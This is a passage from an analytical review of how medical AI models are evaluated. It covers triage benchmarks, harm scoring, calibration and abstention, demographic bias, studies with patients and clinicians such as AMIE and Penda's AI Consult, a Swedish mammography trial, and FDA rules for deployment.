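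Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format. These are the under-triage rates for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

| Format | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
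| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer by letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in free text | 50% |

In free text, the models typically advised someone with suspected ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Two language models used to grade the answers classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours", so it counted as a miss. A physician who reviewed a small sample of the answers considered the advice safe and did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department.

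These results support OpenAI's point that the format matters, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to it. They also show little progress, since with the original wording the newer models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of responses, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same 60 vignettes. A better test would let the model ask questions and give it the patient's answers before scoring its final advice.

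### Scoring the harm in an answer

Some benchmarks now score the possible harm directly. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians prepared 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases are text only. For each one, the researchers listed dozens of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9:

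- Omitting an action rated 7, 8 or 9 counts as a mild, moderate or severe error.
- Recommending an action rated 3, 2 or 1 also counts as a mild, moderate or severe error.
- Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and count as neither.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Across 24 AI systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have produced a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor could easily overlook because the recommendations the answer does include may all be sound.

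The rates probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the grading software often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, and a doctor might have filled the gap. Specialised clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, whereas general models did better in the NYU Langone comparison. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of system therefore needs to know whether a test measured the overall quality of answers or their most severe errors.

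### Confidence and declining to answer

A model's errors are less dangerous if it can identify the cases in which it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 image questions and states its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| 75% | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 55% | 150 | 60 | 40% |

Its accuracy is 69%. A common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

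ECE = 0.60 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.25 × |0.75 − 0.60| + 0.15 × |0.55 − 0.40| = 0.15

The model is overconfident by 15 points, but its confidence is still informative. A hospital could use only the answers with 95% confidence and pass the rest to a doctor, which is called abstention. *EVADE* (2026), which presents an abstention method for medical images, uses two measures, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, here 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 20%, compared with 31% if the model answered everything. The doctor would get 400 cases, including 210 that the model had answered correctly, and the hospital would still use 120 wrong answers.

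Good calibration alone does not let a hospital tell which answers to check. A model that was right 69% of the time and stated 69% confidence for every answer would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

Measurements on medical images show widespread overconfidence. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on three sets of questions, including Slake. They asked each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers to estimate the model's confidence. These are the results for one family of models in three sizes:

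| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% |

The largest model was more accurate than the smallest, but just as overconfident. Changing the instructions did not reliably help either. What did help was Platt scaling, which converts a confidence score s into a corrected probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

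The researchers fitted a and b to cases with known answers. For open-ended questions, this lowered the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. However, Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the answers from least to most confident, so it can't improve the choice of which ones to pass to a doctor. On questions with fixed answers, a correct answer from Qwen3-VL-8B had only a 55% chance of ranking above a wrong one, compared with 50% for random ordering. Adding a measure of whether each answer was grounded in the image improved the ranking by about five points on average across the models.

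Frontier models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), diagnoses given the highest confidence rating agreed with dermatologists 67% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The models' confidence in their first choice hardly varied between cases that the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard, so it would be a poor guide to which patients need a specialist.

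A more accurate model isn't necessarily less confident when it is wrong. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested models on brain MRI scans, and the most accurate one also had the highest average confidence in its wrong answers, at 96.8%. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of all answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Confident errors also occur in text-only triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent, every time with high confidence.

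Training can make a model's stated confidence more realistic. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small MedGemma and another open model for this purpose, and calibration error fell by at least 60% without a loss of accuracy. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes similar training for written reports, so that software can flag the doubtful ones for a doctor.

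Chapagai and colleagues give a real example of abstention. At two hospitals in Hanoi, 57% of one classifier's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%. They also tried selecting flags by heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the score. Keeping the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest reduced the error rate only to 50%, and at the NIH this method was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

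### Patients for whom a model is less accurate

A model that is right for 95% of patients in a large group and 56% in a small one can still have an average accuracy of 91.1%, if the small group makes up a tenth of all patients:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 56% = 91.1%

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps in CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays paired with their reports. The researchers used X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero performed about as well as radiologists on several findings, with an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid around the lung. The researchers then compared how often it missed disease in different groups.

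Among 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well on the Spanish X-rays, the gap in missed cases between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest gap between the sexes was 24 points, for multiple nodules in the lung. Some of these figures are based on few patients. For example, only 102 X-rays showed multiple nodules. On a much larger US set, the model wrongly cleared women, young adults and Black patients more often than others, and Black women even more often. In other sets, radiologists who read some of the same X-rays as the model showed smaller gaps.

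Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. This suggests that the model gave lower scores to some groups overall, so a single threshold was too strict for them. A hospital might reduce the gaps with a different threshold for each group, but it would have to decide whether using a patient's race this way is acceptable. A simple program could use the model's internal data to predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, whereas radiologists guessed race from the X-rays only slightly better than chance.

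CheXzero is older and much narrower than current general models. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases. They changed only the race and sex in the patient's written history. With the images, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 48% and 51% for every group. (With a written description of the findings instead of the images, it was above 80%.)

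The study by Horiuchi and colleagues gives little evidence of bias in the models' accuracy. They conclude that the models were biased because 10 of 216 comparisons by race and four of 72 by sex were statistically significant, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11 significant results by race and four by sex. The study also doesn't show that the problem in CheXzero has gone away, because the images never changed, and a model could ignore the word "female" and still miss more disease on women's X-rays.

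A lack of significant differences between patient groups can also be misleading. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant differences by sex, age or race in the quality of a new model's chest X-ray reports. Yet the average score for non-white women was almost a fifth lower than for white women, so the test may have included too few patients to detect a real gap. A model can also have small gaps between groups but perform poorly overall. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a small general model had the smallest gaps in report quality by race and age, but its overall score was less than half that of the model trained to reduce such gaps.

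Even in text-only tests, a patient's demographic details can change a model's prediction. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, for which researchers changed only the sex, race or ethnicity in a case and asked for the patient's risk of death or cost of care. The 16 models averaged 0.11 for consistency across races, and none scored above 0.5. Consistency is a strict standard for risk of death, which differs between groups in the population, but a different prediction for an otherwise identical patient needs a medical reason.

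A model's accuracy can also depend on how patients write. When Gourabathina and colleagues made patient descriptions more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's triage accuracy fell by ten points. Some of the rewriting may have changed the medical meaning. In cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all the changes of tone and gender, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed.

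### Moving to another hospital

When Chapagai and colleagues tested their classifiers on X-rays from Stanford instead of the NIH, one classifier's average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824. But its sensitivity for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, meaning it flagged only one of the 121 Stanford X-rays that showed the condition.

The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The classifier still tended to score X-rays with oedema higher than those without it, but nearly all the scores at Stanford fell below the threshold the researchers had set at the NIH. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would not have noticed that the threshold no longer worked.

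Some results improved. The other classifier's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0% at Stanford. The average AUROC was higher in Hanoi than at the NIH, probably because the answer key was more reliable. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that classifiers usually kept their sensitivity at other hospitals but lost specificity, so they raised more false alarms. A hospital can't predict from the published results which kind of error will increase.

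Multimodal models' results also vary by site. Radiologists rated Med-Gemini's reports more highly on the Indian X-rays than on the US ones, although the two sets contained different mixes of patients. A hospital using a classifier can correct for some of the differences between sites by choosing a new threshold based on its own X-rays, but it can't do this with a multimodal model that writes only "no pulmonary oedema" and gives no score.

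## Studies with doctors and patients

Most of the scores so far measure a model working alone. In practice, a person decides what to tell the model, reads its answer and chooses what to do, and each of these steps can go wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure three kinds of outcome separately. A model outcome is the quality of the model's answer, which is all a benchmark measures. A user outcome is the quality of the decision a patient or doctor makes with the model's help. A patient outcome is what happens to someone's health, such as a recovery or a stay in hospital.

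### Members of the public asking for advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were ill. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

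The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. These are the shares of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up:

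| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the cases were lost because the model never suggested a relevant condition during the conversation. The other losses happened after it had suggested one. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, participants used its correct suggestions only about half the time.

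The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers included one, about 47% of the control group's answers would.

The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action, which they did in about 43% of cases overall. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The models working alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average.

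### How the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The models also gave participants too many wrong suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

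Some of the advice was inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended that someone in the UK call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants differed in how much they trusted the chatbot. One explained a decision by writing "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Some noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation to correct it.

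### Why exam scores and simulated patients missed the problem

To find out whether MedQA scores could have predicted these results, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above the exam's pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of participants using it got that scenario right. Models' scores on the questions for each scenario were largely unrelated to how well participants did.

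Simulated patients were little better as a guide to how real people would do. The researchers had a language model play each participant, talk to the chatbot and answer the same questions. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real participants. When choosing what to do, they were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while real people varied much more. The ChatGPT Health triage test couldn't have detected these failures either, because its researchers wrote the messages themselves.

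The study has several limitations. The models working alone had an advantage, because doctors had already written down all the important facts. The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms differently. The ten scenarios covered mostly common conditions and contained no images. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

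### Patient actors with photographs and heart traces

A model can deal with missing information by asking for it. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for medical conversations, does this with images as well as symptoms. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, built a version on Gemini 2.0 Flash that works in three phases:

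1. It takes the patient's history and keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information. If the patient mentions a rash, it asks for a photograph, and it can ask for another from a different angle.
2. It asks questions that could confirm or rule out the possible diagnoses. It then presents the most likely ones, explains them with details from the image and proposes a plan.
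3. It answers the patient's remaining questions.

The researchers compared AMIE with 19 primary care physicians in 105 scenarios that included skin photographs, heart traces or medical documents. In each scenario, the same trained actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. The actor could upload the image if AMIE or the physician asked for it. Three specialists rated each of the 210 consultations.

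AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate overall, but this lead was statistically significant only for scenarios with documents. With skin photographs and heart traces, the difference could have been due to chance, partly because each group contained fewer scenarios. Specialists also rated AMIE higher on seven of nine measures of how it handled images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures.

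AMIE did worst on heart traces in a separate automated test, in which another model simulated the patient. Its first diagnosis was correct in 28% of those cases, compared with 84% for a set of skin photographs and 98% for documents.

The researchers designed the scenarios so that neither the history nor the image was enough alone. Diagnoses were more accurate when specialists judged that AMIE had used the image properly, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the image had helped. But an easy case makes both good reasoning and a correct diagnosis more likely, so the link could arise even if the image contributed little. Repeating the conversations without the images would be a more direct test.

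The format also put the physicians at a disadvantage, because they normally see patients in person or by video and here they had to type. The actors had the scenario on the screen throughout, so they were unlikely to forget a symptom as a real patient might. The histories for the photographs and heart traces were written to match public images and may not resemble those of the actual patients. Every member of the research team worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the time. Like Microsoft's simulated diagnosis test, the comparison can show that a system is worth trying with patients but not that it helps them.

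### AMIE with 100 patients in Boston

The first of those trials with patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a text-only version of AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment answered AMIE's questions about their symptoms in a chat up to five days beforehand. AMIE also gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the conversation and a summary before the visit.

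Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. Two of the 100 patients had missed their appointment, which left 98:

| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 74% |
| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% |

A case counted toward the 90% even if the correct diagnosis was seventh on AMIE's list, or if a suggestion was very close but not exact, so the figure is not the share of patients whom AMIE diagnosed correctly. A long list can help a doctor avoid missing something, but each extra possibility may lead to another test.

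The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE, because the doctors could read its suggestions before they saw the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE's suggestions may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these unconfirmed cases, which is consistent with such influence, but the cases may also have been easier.

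Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could also examine patients and read their medical records and AMIE's notes. AMIE had no access to medical records and couldn't examine anyone, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done with the same information.

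A supervising physician watched every conversation by screen-sharing and never had to stop one for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. Supervisors did step in three times, to check one patient's symptoms for a possible emergency, to tell another when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would recognise one. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

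The study also had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. Google has since begun a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as ongoing.

### When doctors trust a model too much or too little

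Boston doctors who had read AMIE's notes completed 44 surveys, and in 57% of these they said the notes had definitely or probably changed what they did. Whether that is good depends on which suggestions doctors follow. They can accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, or they can reject good advice.

Suppose a doctor and a model each decide whether 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax. The doctor alone is right on 80 and the model on 90, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72 X-rays, only the model is right on 18, only the doctor on 8, and neither on 2. Let a be the share of the 18 cases in which the doctor switches to the model's correct answer, and b the share of the 8 cases in which the doctor switches to its wrong one. The number of correct final decisions is then:

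72 + 18a + 8(1 − b)

| Doctor's response to disagreement | a | b | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recognises who is right | 100% | 0% | 98 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Follows the model half the time | 50% | 50% | 85 |
| Never follows the model | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Follows it mainly when it is wrong | 25% | 75% | 78.5 |

A doctor who always followed the model would be right more often than when working alone, but would misread eight X-rays that they would otherwise have read correctly. In the last row, the doctor does worse with the model than without it, even though the model is more accurate than the doctor. This could happen if the model's mistakes sounded more convincing than its correct but surprising findings.

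Doctors have often gained little from accurate models. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI did better on its own. In another study they cite, physicians with a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. A model's score on prepared cases leaves out much of what a doctor does, so these results don't mean that hospitals should remove the doctor.

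### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often work without a doctor, see most of the patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends their typed notes to GPT-4o as they work. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinical officer has to open a red alert before continuing, but can ignore the advice.

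The timing of the alerts mattered as much as their content. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. People also stopped reading the red alerts when there were too many. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, since advice had to arrive before the decision to be useful.

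*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI Consult tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

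The reviewers judged the care from the written notes. A tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make their care look better even if they treat patients the same way, so some of the measured improvement may come from the fuller notes. Reviews of the visits by language models showed larger improvements than the doctors' reviews did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool. OpenAI staff were also among the researchers, which made an independent trial more valuable.

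### What the randomised trial found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), reported that trial. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the work, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though some of the researchers worked for Penda. The trial measured all three kinds of outcome:

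| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Red-alert advice that experts rated definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% of 1,000 alerts |
| User | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Odds 1.74 times as high with AI Consult |
| User | Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds 1.71 times as high with AI Consult |
| Patient | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI Consult, 2.0% without |

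The advice was usually good and the notes improved, but the trial found no significant effect on treatment failure. After adjustment for the clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The adjusted result favours AI Consult, although its raw failure rate was slightly higher. The two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

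A benefit is hard to detect in primary care because most patients recover whatever the clinical officer does, which leaves few failures to prevent. Hospital stays and deaths are even rarer, and by one estimate a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult, but a trial of this size could miss a rare harm.

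The use of the red alerts suggests another reason for the small effect. Experts reviewed how clinical officers responded to 1,000 of them:

| Response to the advice | Number | Experts considered the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

The main problem with these alerts was that clinical officers trusted the advice too little. They didn't follow all of it in 805 cases, and the experts considered this justified in only 104. The experts may have been too strict, since they worked from records and a clinical officer might have known, for example, that a patient couldn't afford a test. Clinical officers who get used to green lights may also check their own work less carefully, a form of automation bias that a review of red alerts can't detect.

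WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case that shows how much the result of using an AI tool can depend on the user. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She believes she would have missed it without the tool, AI Consult. But the tool worked only from typed notes, so she had to listen to the heart herself and recognise the sound.

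The trial tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, in a network of private city clinics that already checked its staff's work regularly. A newer model might give better advice, and a clinic with lower standards might benefit more. Neither Penda study included images. The AMIE comparison with actors was the only study described here that tested a general model with both people and images.

### Breast screening in Sweden

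A much larger trial tested AI on a narrow medical imaging task. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed about 106,000 Swedish women who had breast X-rays between April 2021 and December 2022 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is standard. In the other group, a specialised AI system helped radiologists detect cancer and sorted the X-rays by whether they needed one reader or two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

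| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Earlier results from the trial had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are especially important because screening either missed them or came too early to find them. They were 12% less common with AI, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, as estimated from the rates. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was no worse than standard reading by this measure, and it succeeded.

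The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. In this trial, interval cancers count as the ones that screening missed:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, so higher sensitivity doesn't show how many women benefited. Longer follow-up could help show this, since earlier diagnosis should lead to fewer advanced cancers later.

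This result does not transfer to a general multimodal model that accepts mammograms. The Swedish system handled one kind of image and one disease, and radiologists used its output at fixed points in their work. A general model responds in text to whatever a user asks, so its answer can change with the wording of the question, and it may describe an image that it never received. The trial provides no estimate of how many cancers such a model would miss or how many healthy women it would send for further tests.

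The trial also didn't test letting the software clear women without a radiologist. At least one radiologist read each X-ray in the AI group and could overrule the system.

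## What regulators and hospitals require before use

A regulator's permission, like the result of the Swedish mammography trial, applies only to a product's intended use: its purpose, users, patients and setting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). (GenAI is generative AI, which writes text or makes images.)

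The same mistake can be harmless in one use and fatal in another. If a model omits a pneumothorax from a draft X-ray report, a radiologist who looks at the image can add it, but if the model tells a patient at home that the X-ray is normal, the mistake may go unnoticed. A score such as 91.1% on MedQA isn't tied to particular patients, users or settings, so a regulator can't use it to weigh benefits against harms.

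Most AI devices authorised in the US went through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists intended use first among the things the FDA compares, followed by technology and test results.

Google also distinguishes MedGemma from the medical products built on it. The model's licence, the Health AI Developer Foundations terms of use, lets developers adapt it but leaves them responsible for any authorisation their products need. The model card likewise warns against using the outputs directly for diagnosis or treatment.

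### Introducing a report-drafting tool

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft chest X-ray reports. (The numbers and limits in this example are illustrative, not official requirements.) The hospital first defines the intended use. The model will draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department, and a radiologist will examine every image and edit and sign every report. This excludes children, CT scans and night shifts without a radiologist. The hospital also measures how long reports take now and how many errors they contain. If the supplier has no evidence for this use, or the tool lacks the authorisation it needs, the project stops here or becomes a research study.

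Next, the hospital tests the model on its own past X-rays. The cases should be consecutive, because hand-picked ones tend to be clearer. Radiologists who didn't write the original reports count missed findings, invented findings and left-right mix-ups, separately for each serious condition and patient group. The team also submits blank images and other patients' X-rays to check whether the model still produces reports.

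Rare conditions determine how many X-rays the test needs. Suppose the hospital will accept a model that misses fewer than 5% of pneumothoraces. A model that missed exactly 5% would still find all of 60 cases about once in 22 tests:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Finding all 60 pneumothorax cases would be fairly good evidence that the model meets the limit. If 1% of the hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, the test needs about 6,000 X-rays to include 60 cases. Searching old reports for the word "pneumothorax" would be quicker, but would find only the cases that a radiologist had noticed. The rollout stops if the model exceeds a limit that the hospital set before seeing the results.

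The model then runs silently, which means it receives new X-rays as they arrive, but the treating doctors don't see its drafts. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this method, also called shadow deployment, among those the FDA is considering. It can expose problems that the test on past cases misses, such as images that fail to arrive or drafts that appear after the radiologist has finished. The hospital measures these failures along with the model's errors, and stops the silent run if drafts reach the wrong patient's file or errors exceed those in the earlier test.

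A model running silently may also find a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed. Waiting until the end of the study to review such disagreements could harm a patient, so the hospital must decide beforehand who will review them and how quickly.

Silent running can't show how radiologists respond to drafts, so a small group then starts using the tool, ideally with drafts for a random half of the X-rays. The hospital measures total reporting time, including corrections, and has other radiologists check the signed reports. It would stop the rollout if the signed reports had more errors, even if the work went faster, or if radiologists regularly signed drafts within seconds, a likely sign of automation bias.

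One study has tested this kind of use in a live radiology practice. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that the model's drafts saved more than 63 hours of documentation, reducing the radiologist shifts needed from about 79 to 67. The model also screened 97,651 studies for unexpected, clinically significant pneumothoraces, with a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flagged 78 such cases but missed more than a quarter of the total. Allowing for rounding, the specificity implies roughly 50 to 150 false alarms, so a flag may have been wrong about as often as right. The study wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the time saved.

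If the tool enters routine use, the hospital keeps checking a sample of reports, but a small sample can easily miss a rise in errors. Suppose 2% of signed reports contain a serious error, and the rate then doubles to 4%. If the hospital checks 50 reports a week and raises the alarm at four errors, it would detect the change in only about one week in seven. Pooling eight weeks, or 400 reports, and raising the alarm at 14 errors would detect it nearly three times in four, but the tool would remain in use during those eight weeks. The hospital therefore also needs a quick way for radiologists to report a dangerous draft, and someone with authority to switch the tool off.

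### US rules

US law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't process or analyse a medical image, a signal such as a heart trace, or a pattern such as continuous glucose readings.
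2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that drafts a report from an X-ray fails the first condition, no matter who checks the draft. In a similar example from the FDA, a program turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to review. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this program if it meets the other conditions. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device under FDA oversight. A model that only answers text questions could therefore avoid rules that would apply if it also interpreted images.

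"Medical image" here includes photographs taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute said in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that he expected little effect on traditional radiology AI.

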